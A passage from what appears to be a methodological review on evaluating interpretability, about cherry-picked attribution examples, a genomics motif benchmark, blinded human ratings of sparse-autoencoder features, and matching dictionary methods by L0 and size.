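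Both reviews raise a problem that would remain even if every researcher printed a random sample. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate it with two heatmaps for a photograph that a model has labelled as a bird. Nobody can tell by looking at either heatmap whether the explanation is faithful. If the heatmap highlights the bird, the model may be sound and the explanation faithful, or the model may be using something irrelevant in the background that the explanation missed. If it highlights the background, either the model is flawed and the explanation correctly shows the flaw, or the model is fine and the explanation is wrong.

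Researchers who drop ugly heatmaps exaggerate a method's quality, and they may also discard accurate evidence that the model is flawed. If they compare two methods on such a model, the method that hides the flaw more often will produce the nicer figure.

### A survey and a benchmark in genomics

The most detailed evidence comes from genomics. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, surveyed how researchers interpret machine-learning models of genomic data and then measured how misleading a few good examples can be.

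The survey began with 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025, found by searching the abstracts in a large database for combinations of terms on interpretability, genomics and machine learning. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the full texts and recorded the interpretability methods in each paper, the kind of validation, the number of individual successes shown, and any reported failure. It then checked its answers against the text. One author checked 100 random papers by hand and agreed with the model 98 per cent of the time.

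In 86 per cent of the papers, the researchers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half of the studies relied on visual inspection, and only 2.81 per cent tested their interpretations in laboratory experiments. Most papers presented one to three successful examples, and the researchers usually did not report whether they had looked at other cases or whether any had failed.

I̶t would be a mistake to lean on the exact figures.

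Some of the papers may not interpret a model, since "attention mechanism", the name of a common model component, was enough to match the interpretability part of the search. A paper that prints three successes counts as having three successes whether or not it also scores a whole test set. High agreement between coders means less when most papers have the same answer. If 95 papers in 100 report no failure, a coder who always answers "none" is right 95 per cent of the time. Still, errors of this size wouldn't change the finding that papers usually show one to three successes instead of reporting rates.

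The benchmark concerns transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each factor prefers a short pattern of DNA letters, called a motif. A model reads a stretch of DNA and predicts whether a given factor binds there, and an attribution method then scores each letter's contribution to the prediction. Biologists already know where many of the motifs are, so Zhou and colleagues could check whether the high scores fall on them.

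One study trained three genomic models on about 289,000 sequences for five factors and tested them on about 11,500 others, all from a chromosome held out of training. It applied five attribution methods to each model: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in-silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. Over 88,000 of the sequences had experimentally supported motif positions.

A method's score on one sequence was the fraction of the true motif covered by the motif-length window with the highest total attribution. If the motif has ten letters and the window covers seven of them, the score is 0.7. The table gives the results for one of the models, Nucleotide Transformer v3.

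| Factor | Reason for including it | Model's accuracy | Typical overlap with the known motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | 95% | Median above 0.5 for all five methods |
| MAX | Long, clear motif | 89% | Medians of about 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Motif of only about six letters | 94% | Medians of about 0.2 to 0.4, and near zero for the categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 | Binds in regions rich in G and C | 87% | Near zero for all five methods |
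| TBP | Binds in regions rich in A and T | 85% | Near zero for all five methods |

Zhou and colleagues included CTCF and MAX as easy cases, on which any valid method must succeed. The methods failed on one of these two cases as well as on the hard ones.

Yet good-looking examples were easy to find. Zhou and colleagues show one sequence where the high LIME scores fall exactly on the motif and another where they fall entirely outside it, and report that for most factors the failures are far more common. They don't count how many sequences would make a good figure. But if a method did well on 1 per cent of the 2,313 TBP sequences with known motifs, a researcher would have 23 to choose from, and the typical paper in the survey shows three at most. At that success rate, three sequences drawn at random would all look good about one time in a million.

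A model can predict SP1 binding quite well from the overall share of G and C, without using the motif. A faithful explanation of that model would miss the motif, so the low overlap doesn't prove that the attribution methods explained the models incorrectly.

A separate test masked the letters in order of attributed importance and tracked the model's prediction. For SP1 and TBP, the prediction hardly fell, whichever method ranked the letters. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that no method reliably found what drives the predictions. But if the model relies on letters spread over the whole sequence, no order would make the prediction fall quickly. The benchmark is a more reliable test of the claim that genomics papers usually make, that the method finds real biology.

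The five methods also disagreed with each other. The average rank correlation between any two methods' scores was at most 0.373. For the 20 highest-scoring letters, the closest pair of methods had a Jaccard similarity of 0.494, which means they shared about 13 of their top 20. Jaccard similarity divides the shared positions by all the positions that either method picked, so two lists of 20 with 13 in common score 13 ÷ 27, or 0.48. Zhou and colleagues therefore understate the overlap when they describe it as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions.

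### Rules modelled on clinical trials

Zhou and colleagues want interpretability studies to work more like clinical trials, which require careful design and a report of adverse events. A trial has a list of enrolled patients, so readers can see how many of those who took the drug got better, whereas a figure with three attribution maps doesn't show how many examples were tried or how many gave good results.

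They propose seven guidelines in three tiers, according to the effort involved. The lowest tier is meant to be mandatory in genomics:

- Apply at least three methods of different kinds, and report how far they agree.
- Compare the results with random importance scores or shuffled sequences.
- Define numerical criteria for success before looking at any explanations.
- Score every test case and report the distribution. If the paper shows examples, say how the researchers selected them and how representative they are.

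The middle tier adds tests of whether masking the important positions changes the prediction more than masking random ones, and repeats the evaluation under different conditions, such as confident and uncertain predictions. The highest tier covers laboratory work, for which researchers should draw cases at random from the full range of attribution scores, register them beforehand, and publish all the results, including failures.

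That last tier answers the objection that laboratory experiments already settle whether an interpretation is right. They do so only for the cases tested, and they are expensive, so a study can test only a handful. If researchers pick those cases for their high scores, they learn where the method succeeds but not how often it fails. Zhou and colleagues also reject the defense that some attribution methods have mathematical guarantees, because scores guaranteed to add up to the change in the prediction may still not fall on the motif.

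One part of Zhou and colleagues' framework looks doubtful given their own results. Under the recommended workflow, researchers should stop if the methods strongly disagree, because the explanations are then likely to be unreliable. But agreement was low for every factor, including CTCF, where all five methods found the motif reasonably well, so following this rule would mean discarding the benchmark's one success. A rank correlation over a whole sequence mostly reflects the order of the unimportant letters, so it can be low even when the methods agree on the motif. Zhou and colleagues also report no random baseline for their own overlap scores, although they ask others for one.

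The rules on criteria, distributions and selection don't have this weakness, and they carry over easily from DNA sequences to dictionary features.

### What selected examples are good for

None of this means that researchers should stop choosing examples. Some questions can't be answered with a random sample of reasonable size. Suppose one feature in 10,000 is of a certain kind, such as features for DNA sequences. The chance of finding at least one in 300 random draws is

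1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ = 0.03

or 3 per cent. A 95 per cent chance takes about 30,000 draws. In a dictionary of a million features there would be around 100 of this kind, and a researcher who looked only at random samples would probably report none. Anyone who cares about rare features has to go looking for them.

Researchers can also test a selected feature rigorously. For each of their case studies, Bricken and colleagues try to show that the feature is active almost only in the context it is supposed to represent, that it is usually active when that context is present, that it has suitable effects on the output, that it doesn't correspond to a single neuron, and that a similar feature appears in another model. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of their training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share rises from 25 per cent where the feature is barely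 active to 98 per cent where its activation exceeds 5. These figures are informative regardless of how the researchers found the feature.

Features that are easy to analyse may well be cleaner than most. Arabic has its own range of character codes, so a simple program can recognise it, but a program that recognises text about fantasy games would be hard to write. Bricken and colleagues also assess the typical feature separately, partly through blinded ratings, and publish all the features so that readers can view them in random order.

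The defence gets weaker when a figure compares two methods. Suppose it shows six selected photographs on which attribution method A gives a better map than method B. This establishes that A is sometimes better, but the figure could look the same whether A was better on 500 photographs out of 1,000 or on only ten.

A study can compare whether two methods each have a unit for a given concept, but it has to search the units of both. Bricken and colleagues did this for the Arabic feature. They looked for neurons with Arabic script among their 20 strongest examples and found only one. Of that neuron's 20 examples, one was in Arabic, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic. They also looked for the neuron whose activations best matched the feature's over about 40 million examples, and it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. This is good evidence that the dictionary has a unit for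 Arabic script and the neurons don't.

The search started from a feature that the dictionary was known to contain, so its result isn't evidence about which set of units covers more contexts. Someone could instead start from an unusually clear neuron and find nothing like it in the dictionary. A fair comparison would fix a list of contexts before anyone looks at either set, then search both sets equally hard for the best unit in each context. If one method had a good unit for 40 out of 50 contexts and the other for 30, that would be a meaningful difference in rates, measured over contexts instead of features.

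Such a contest favours larger dictionaries, but for a user who plans to search for particular features, this is a genuine advantage.

### Disclosing a success rate

Researchers can show their best examples and state how many cases they tried and how many worked. This takes little work and is more informative than hand-picked examples alone, though less informative than a full random evaluation. Räuker and colleagues similarly say that a paper should state explicitly if its method succeeds only in limited cases.

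One of the sample papers that Zhou and colleagues describe in the instructions for their language model reports failures as well as successes. Its researchers tried to identify where two proteins touch. They report that integrated gradients found the right places for seven of ten protein pairs and highlighted regions far from the contact for the other three. Seven out of ten is a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent interval from about 35 to 93 per cent if the pairs were a random sample. But readers learn far more from it than they would from seven successes with no mention of the other pairs.

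A method's success rate depends on which prompts count as attempts. Suppose a researcher starts on 40 prompts, abandons 20 early because they look unpromising, and gets a useful explanation for 10 of the rest. The success rate is 50 per cent of the prompts finished or 25 per cent of the prompts started, and only the second figure includes the abandoned prompts. Even that figure may overstate how well the method works if the researcher chose the 40 prompts expecting it to do well on them. The criterion for success matters too, especially if the person applying it invented the method.

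Success rates disclosed in two papers can't be compared directly if the papers used different prompts or criteria. A method that succeeds on 25 per cent of difficult prompts may be better than one that succeeds on 60 per cent of easy prompts, and the only way to find out is to run both on the same prompts and apply the same criterion. Readers can also be misled when only one paper discloses its rate. If one paper reports a success rate of 25 per cent and another shows three perfect examples, a reader may well prefer the second method, although its true rate could be 1 per cent.

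## Blinded ratings of randomly drawn features

Even when researchers test two methods on the same cases and by the same criterion, the person who applies the criterion has often invented one of the methods. In a blinded rating, the researcher mixes randomly drawn features from both methods and hides where each one came from until all the ratings are in. This compares the two feature rates directly, but it is slow, so the published studies are small.

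### How the design works

The researcher first fixes the sampling frame for each method, with the same exclusions for both, so that nobody can later drop a group of features because it turned out to be hard to interpret. Such a group can be large. In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda describes training an SAE on another one-layer model. More than half of the SAE's features formed a cluster in which each feature was active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of them had the same encoder direction, which he failed to interpret. Dropping a cluster like this after the ratings would greatly raise the feature rate.

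The researchers then draw the same number of features at random from each frame, which rules out hand-picking. A script prepares a display for each feature, using the same body of text, number of examples and layout for both methods. The display should leave out the feature's index number, because an index of 60,000 would tell raters that the feature came from the larger dictionary.

The script then shuffles the two sets together so that any drift in a rater's judgements is spread over both methods. Raters get tired, and their standards change as they learn what to look for. If they rated one set after the other, and a rater accepted 80 per cent of the first 50 features and 70 per cent of the next 50 for these reasons alone, the method rated first would gain a lead of 10 points.

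Hiding the source of each feature guards against bias from the rater's expectations. A rater who expects SAE features to be clear may unintentionally search longer for a pattern in an SAE feature than in a neuron.

The rater judges every feature by a rubric written beforehand, and the researcher reveals which method each feature came from only after all the ratings are final. Anyone who sees the methods' scores before then can reconsider the borderline cases, or decide that "maybe" counts as a yes because it helps the method they favour.

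Blinding can still fail if the two methods' features look different. A rater who finds four unrelated topics in one display will suspect that it shows a neuron. The researcher can ask raters to guess which method each feature came from. If they are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. If they are right more often, the result is harder to interpret, because they may be judging by how clear the feature is, which is what the study is meant to measure.

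### Features against neurons

Bricken and colleagues used this design in 2023 to compare SAE features with neurons in their one-layer model. The only rater was Adam Jermyn, a co-author who had also helped write the rubric. He scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, with the intervals spread evenly between zero and each unit's maximum activation.

For each unit, he formed an interpretation from the examples in all the intervals and from the output tokens that the unit makes more likely. He then gave points as follows:

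| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted output tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some output tokens don't fit, whether their effects differ clearly in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, not 15, because the fourth item doesn't apply when the third gets a perfect score. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. The paper treats scores above 8 as quite interpretable but describes this threshold as very subjective.

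One early reader complained online that the paper described the rating vaguely, and doubted how useful the interpretations were in absolute terms. The appendix includes the whole rubric, which resolves the first complaint but gives some reason for the doubt. The highlighted tokens account for only 5 of the 14 points, so an interval whose tokens don't fit the interpretation at all can still score 9, above the threshold, if everything else is perfect. This matters less for the comparison with neurons, since features and neurons were rated with the same rubric.

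The effective sample is also smaller than 412, because the study covered only 162 units and intervals from the same unit share an interpretation.

There was only one rater, so we don't know how far a second would have agreed, and Jermyn may well have guessed which units were neurons. But a gap between 0 and 12 is too wide for mild favouritism to explain, and Bricken and colleagues also found that features did better than neurons in a test without a human rater. They gave the language model Claude a description of each unit and asked whether the unit promotes particular output tokens. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, where guessing gives 50 per cent. So the typical live feature of this SAE was very probably clearer than the typical neuron.

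### When the ratings come out close

Comparisons between two kinds of sparse dictionary have produced much smaller differences. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained at layer 15 of the language model Pythia-410M. They shuffled the features, looked at the strongest activating examples of each, and checked which dictionary each came from only after rating all 100.

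| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Of these, active on a single token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that transcoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features, which they say suggests that using transcoders doesn't reduce interpretability. In their sample, 82 per cent of transcoder features were rated interpretable, against 76 per cent of SAE features. The 95 per cent interval for this 6-point difference runs from about −10 to 22, so transcoders could be much better or 10 points worse. The result is therefore weak evidence that transcoders are no less interpretable. They would have needed nearly 500 features per method to reduce the margin of error to 5 points either way.

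The second row of the table leaves out features that are active whenever one particular token appears, which are easy to interpret but provide little information beyond the token itself. The count is then 35 for the transcoder and 22 for the SAE, a lead of 26 points with an interval from about 7 to 45. It would be unwise to make much of this lead, because anyone who searches a table for a wide gap will usually find one. Still, it's a good hypothesis to test on a new sample, and it shows how much the result can depend on what counts as a success.

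*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study. The penalty in a standard SAE pushes activations towards zero, so it systematically underestimates how active its features are. A gated SAE computes separately which features are active and how strongly, and applies the penalty only to which features are active. It needs about half as many active features as a standard SAE for a comparable reconstruction. The study used ratings to check whether its features are as clear as a standard SAE's.

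Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The features came from SAEs at three kinds of site, in five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma. For each site and layer, each rater judged one random feature from the standard SAE and one from the gated SAE, except for one Gemma rater who judged two of each.

The statistical test compares these features in pairs. The two features in a pair may be unrelated, but they share a model, site, layer and rater. A strict rater lowers the scores of both, so this effect cancels out in the difference. The study also covers 27 combinations of site and layer, so it depends much less on the peculiarities of one dictionary than a comparison at a single layer does.

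With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 0 to 0.26. A difference of 0.13 would arise, for example, if the gated feature were rated one step higher in 13 of 100 pairs and tied in the rest. The one-sided test gave p = 0.060. For each model alone, the interval extends below zero, from −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia and from −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma.

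Rajamanoharan and colleagues say they can't definitively call the gated features more interpretable, but that these are at least comparable. The interval justifies that wording. Its lower end is at zero, so the gated features are unlikely to be noticeably worse on this scale, which is a stronger conclusion than the transcoder study supports. The interval doesn't show that the two kinds are equal, since it also includes a gain of 0.26.

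The blinding partly failed because a debugging problem meant that the raters judged the Gemma attention SAEs separately, so they knew which site those features came from. This is very unlikely to have favoured either method, since both features in each pair came from the same site and the raters still didn't know which came from gated SAEs. A more serious limitation is that only one person rated each feature, so we can't tell how often another rater would have disagreed, for example by answering "yes" instead of "maybe".

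These comparisons of features are more than two years old and cover models of at most about 7 billion parameters. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 use human raters for different purposes: to check whether language models can replace them, and to judge written descriptions of features.

### Raters who believe any explanation

Blinding protects against a preference for one method, but not against a rater who finds almost everything convincing. People are good at seeing themes in a handful of passages, so a rater asked whether there is a pattern may well find one.

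In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) measured this tendency for explanations of image classifiers. They tested two methods that produce heatmaps over a photograph (GradCAM and BagNet) and two that match parts of the photograph to patches of training images (ProtoPNet and ProtoTree). They ran 19 studies, each covering one method and one task, with 50 participants per study recruited online.

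In the agreement task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four possible predictions, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Trusting every explanation doesn't help in the second task, because participants still have to choose between them. Kim and colleagues also left out the class names and used photographs of bird species that few participants could have identified, so participants had to rely on the explanations. The table shows the results for birds.

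| Method | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed | Correct choice out of four, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the incorrect predictions with each of the four methods. If they had seen only correct predictions, the study would have reported approval of 66 to 76 per cent, and all four methods would have looked useful.

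The ranking also depends on the task. GradCAM did poorly at separating correct from incorrect predictions in the agreement task, with a gap of only 5 points, but came first in the distinction task. When the model was wrong, participants with GradCAM picked the correct class only 26.4 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. When asked instead which class the model had predicted, they identified it 53.6 per cent of the time. So they could often tell which class the model had predicted, but not whether the prediction was right. This helps to explain the difference between the tasks, because knowing the predicted class is enough to do well in the distinction task when the prediction is correct.

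Kim and colleagues hid the correct answer from the participants in these studies, but the participants knew which kind of explanation they were looking at because the instructions described it. Kim and colleagues also simplified the more complicated explanations so that people without much knowledge of machine learning could follow them. A difference between two methods may therefore come partly from how the study presented them. Bird experts might also have done better than these participants.

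Participants' ratings of how well they understood the method were a poor substitute for testing them. The ratings averaged 3.8 on a five-point scale after the task, and fell to 3.5 once participants had seen their results. Some said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

### Finding the intruder

Asking raters "Is this feature interpretable?" has the same weakness as the agreement task, since no answer can be shown to be wrong. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) replaces the question with a test that has a correct answer. The rater sees five passages of 32 tokens each and has to find the intruder. Four of the passages activate the feature, all at a similar strength, while the intruder activates some other feature but not this one. The display highlights the active tokens in the four real examples and a similar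 number of random tokens in the intruder, so the amount of highlighting doesn't reveal the answer.

A rater who imagines a pattern does no better than guessing, which is right only 20 per cent of the time. Raters also don't have to put the pattern into words, which is useful for features that are easy to recognise but hard to describe.

Paulo and Belrose did the human version of the intruder test themselves, on 56 features from SAEs at four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They identified the intruder 65 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent when the examples came from the strongest tenth of activations. They were right more than 80 per cent of the time on a third of the features, and less than 30 per cent of the time on one in seven. They don't say how they chose the 56 features, so these figures may not be good estimates for the whole dictionaries.

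Paulo and Belrose also checked how well automated scores agree with people by correlating human accuracy with four automated measures across the 56 features.

| Automated score | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intruder test taken by Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

Example embedding uses a small model to turn passages into vectors and checks whether the ones that activate the feature lie close together. It is fast, but its result depends little on which token is active. Fuzzing and detection scores test a written description of the feature, so a bad description can make them low even when the feature is clear.

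Some of the disagreement is noise, because people saw only about 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature. If a rater's true accuracy on a feature is 65 per cent, the result from 15 sets will typically be off by about 12 points, so even an ideal automated score wouldn't correlate perfectly with the human results. The correlations are also uncertain because there were few features. For detection, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.67. A language model taking the same test seems to be a reasonable stand-in for a human, and detection scores seem to be a much rougher one.

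The study also reports how well raters agreed, which is rare. Across 40 features, two people's accuracies had a correlation of 0.87. But they judged only three to five sets of passages per feature, and if both saw the same sets, some of the agreement may come from the difficulty of those particular passages.

An automated score can correlate highly with human ratings within each of two methods and still misstate the difference between them. This study did not attempt such a comparison. Claude generally scored features lower than the human raters did, which wouldn't affect the difference if it underrated both methods' features by the same amount. But if it underrated one method's features by 5 points and the other's by 15, it would create a false gap of 10 points. Researchers can check for this by having people rate a blinded random subset of features from both methods, then comparing the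 automated gap with the human one.

### Rating descriptions instead of features

*SAEExplainer*, the 2026 paper on a model trained to describe SAE features, includes a different kind of human evaluation, in which people rate whether the written descriptions accurately capture when features are active. Such ratings compare ways of describing a dictionary but don't measure the quality of the dictionary itself.

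Hiding the methods' names may not be enough to blind the raters, because descriptions have a recognisable style. For one feature, the trained model's description mentions the Dart programming language, one of its libraries and a particular file. The default description on Neuronpedia, a public website of features, mentions only coding syntax and web development. After a few pairs like this, a rater could probably tell the two sources apart. Raters may also favour the more detailed description because it sounds more expert.

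The same examples show a limit of every rating in which people see only stored passages: other text can activate a feature more strongly. When a language model wrote a text to match the description about Dart, the feature's activation reached 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's records. A text written to match the Neuronpedia description didn't activate the feature at all. For another feature, GPT-5 described third-person verbs ending in "-s", and the text written to match that description also produced no activation. The trained model described film titles containing the word "Hates", and the text written to match its description reached 12.4, about four times the recorded maximum.

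These two cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's method, so they don't show how often descriptions go wrong in this way. But a rater who saw "Hates" highlighted in ten passages could reasonably have accepted either description of the second feature. The rater would need a passage with a different verb to tell them apart, and can't ask for one.

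## Matching the feature sets of two methods

A blinded rating can show that one dictionary has clearer features than another, but the method that produced it may not be the reason. The clearer dictionary may also be smaller, come from another layer, or have fewer features active on each token. Researchers try to rule out such explanations by matching, or making the two dictionaries alike in everything except the method. They can set some properties before training, such as the number of features, but others, such as the reconstruction error, result from training.

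### What to hold equal

The first things to match are the model and the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that some transcoder features nearly copy a single neuron. In the language model Gemma 3 4B, such features account for almost none of the activations in the earliest layers and more than half by the middle of the model. A comparison of transcoders with neurons could therefore give very different results at layer 3 and layer 22.

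Both methods should also be trained on the same data, in the same amount and on the same scale. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares eight SAE designs on a network trained on Othello games. All eight have about the same L0, but some were trained on the network's raw activations and others on shifted and rescaled activations. An activation of 3 in one dictionary may therefore be as strong as 30 in another, so a rule like "show examples above 3" would treat the two differently.

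When choosing dictionary sizes, researchers can match either the number of features or the computation used in training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues matched computation by giving standard SAEs 50 per cent more features than gated SAEs, which take up to 1.5 times as much computation to train at the same size. The gap between two methods can also depend on the dictionary size at which researchers compare them. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), with the number of active features fixed at ten, an SAE that picks its active features one after another kept improving its reconstruction as the dictionary grew, while designs that pick them all in one step levelled off.

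Two dictionaries with the same nominal size can have very different numbers of live features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders in two codebases, with the same data, the same layer, 64 active features per token and about 262,000 features in each transcoder. Over roughly 200,000 tokens, 259,000 features were active at least once in the transcoder from one codebase, and only 83,000 in the transcoder from the other. They suspect that the initial weights caused the difference.

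Activation frequency also matters, because common features have more influence than rare ones simply by being active more often. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAE features that reappear after retraining with another seed matter more than features that don't. The reappearing features were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, and the others on 0.18 per cent, so the researchers removed four of the rarer features for each reappearing one. Removing the reappearing features still damaged the reconstruction much more, so frequency alone doesn't explain the difference.

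Matching can go too far, though. If one method reliably leaves fewer dead features, that is an advantage, and comparing equal numbers of live features would hide it. The same is true if one method finds rare features that the other misses. It makes sense to match the properties that the researcher sets, and to report results both with and without matching on the properties that the method itself produces.

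### Equal L0, unequal dictionaries

Studies of SAEs most often match L0, the number of active features per token. A dictionary with an L0 of 100 can reconstruct activations much more easily than one with an L0 of 20, so we would learn little about the methods by comparing their reconstruction errors. But dictionaries with the same L0 can still differ a lot in other properties. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares five designs on the vision model DINOv2, and the table shows the results for one dictionary size and an L0 of about 32.

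| Method | L0 | Variance explained | Consistency between seeds (MCC) | Duplicated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 29 | 93% | 0.75 | 26 |
| TopK | 32 | 96% | 0.88 | 3 |
| BatchTopK | 32 | 96% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Matryoshka | 32 | 95% | 0.67 | 9 |
| MP-SAE | 32 | 96% | 0.69 | 352 |

BatchTopK applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of inputs rather than to each input, Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, and MP-SAE picks features one after another. The ReLU dictionary leaves 7 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the TopK dictionary leaves 4 per cent. TopK and MP-SAE have the same L0 and explain the same share of the variance, but MP-SAE has 352 duplicated features, so a random sample of its features could count the same one twice.

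L0 also doesn't measure how strong the activations are. A feature with an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one with an activation of 10, so a dictionary with many faint activations can have a high L0 even if only a few features activate strongly.

A better approach is to train each method at several L0 values and compare the curves. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this by varying the sparsity penalty. They measured the quality of the reconstruction by putting it back into the language model in place of the original activations and seeing how well the model still predicted text:

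loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) ÷ (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss with zeros instead. If these are 3.0, 3.25 and 8.0, the SAE recovers 1 − 0.25 ÷ 5 = 95 per cent of the loss.

An invented example shows what a single point can miss.

| | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A: loss recovered | 90% | 94% | 97% |
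| Method A: interpretable features | 78% | 72% | 64% |
| Method B: loss recovered | 84% | 90% | 94% |
| Method B: interpretable features | 80% | 75% | 68% |

At an L0 of 40, 75 per cent of B's features are interpretable, compared with 72 per cent of A's. But A recovers as much of the loss at an L0 of 20 as B does at 40, and 78 per cent of A's features are interpretable at that lower L0. So B has the higher percentage at equal L0, and A has the higher percentage at equal reconstruction. Someone who wants short explanations of each token may care more about the first result, and someone who needs the explanation to account for the model's behaviour may care more about the second. A study with one dictionary per method would produce only one of these results.

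Training at several L0 values also gives some protection against a bad training run. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a few of their curves fell where they should have risen, which they attributed to difficulties in training. Anyone who had trained only at an L0 where this happened would have got a misleading result.

### When the matched L0 is wrong

Comparing methods on curves of this kind assumes that every L0 is a legitimate choice, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) dispute in *Sparse but Wrong*. If the model uses about 11 features at a time, an SAE limited to five can reduce its error by learning the wrong features.

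To see why, take two true features with directions at right angles, both with an activation of 1 when active. Suppose the first feature is present in 60 per cent of the second's appearances, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. A correct dictionary must leave one out whenever both appear, for a squared error of 1. If the SAE instead replaces the second direction with one halfway between the two, it reconstructs the pair perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 when the second feature appears alone. Averaged over the second feature's appearances, the error is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the correct dictionary and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for the wrong one.

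Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this on artificial data with known features. In one small case, the data had five features, with two active on average. They started an SAE from the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active features instead of 2, and training moved it away from that solution. One feature was correlated with all the others, and the SAE mixed some of that feature into each of them. When they made the correlations negative, the SAE mixed in a negative amount instead.

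A larger case had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the correct features, also limited to five at a time, had 4.88. Anyone who compared these two dictionaries by their error at matched L0 would choose the wrong one. Plotting error against L0 doesn't fix this, because the wrong dictionary has the lower error at every point below the true L0.

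Real language models don't come with a list of true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a symptom. If many features contain bits of the same underlying feature, their directions should be less close to right angles. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of directions in the dictionary:

c = (sum of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j) ÷ (number of pairs)

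On the artificial data, c was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, c began to rise sharply when L0 fell to around 200. The SAEs also did best near that value on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so if this result holds generally, they are being compared at L0 values where better reconstruction can mean worse features.

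The artificial cases are convincing evidence for the mechanism, but the figure of 200 is much less certain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that c is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 for some models, so it is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. They also found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some features and too low for others. If so, no single L0 is right for the whole dictionary.

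The best L0 may also differ between methods. On Gemma 2 2B, c was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The two behaved similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better on the classification tasks at high L0. The L0 chosen for matching can therefore determine whether the methods appear tied or JumpReLU appears clearly better.

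### Neurons and transcoders on equal terms

Neurons are harder to match with a dictionary, because nobody trained them to be sparse. In the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, each neuron multiplies two numbers:

a = σ(g) × u

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the layer's input, and σ is a smooth function that is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large and positive. The activation a can be positive or negative and is almost never exactly zero. If we counted active neurons the way we count active dictionary features, one layer of Gemma 3 4B would have an L0 of about 10,240, while a typical transcoder has an L0 of about 50.

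Shabalin and Piotrowski made the two comparable in four steps:

1. They treated each neuron as two features, one for positive and one for negative activations. A neuron is strongly positive when g and u are both large and positive, and strongly negative when g is large and positive but u is very negative. These are two different kinds of input, at nearly right angles to each other. The layer then has 20,480 features.
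2. On each token, they kept the k activations with the largest absolute value, usually with k at 32, 64 or 128, and set the rest to zero.
3. They compared neurons and transcoders at the same L0.
4. They collected activating examples for both from the same 10 million tokens of text.

With the neurons prepared in this way, the winner depends on the yardstick.

| Yardstick | Ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
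| Change in the model's predictions (KL divergence) | Neurons, after a trained linear correction | Lower KL across models |
| Reconstruction error | Transcoders | Lower error than neurons with the linear correction |
| 113 classification tasks, one feature per task | Neurons | Mean AUC of 0.877 against 0.849 on Gemma 3 4B |
| Finding two-word phrases | Transcoders | Strongest example contains the phrase for 75.6% of phrases, against 0.0%, on Gemma 3 4B |

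KL divergence measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the sparse substitute replaces the original computation. Reconstruction error measures how much the layer's output changes. The two measures can give different results because an error in a direction that later layers ignore increases reconstruction error but not KL divergence.

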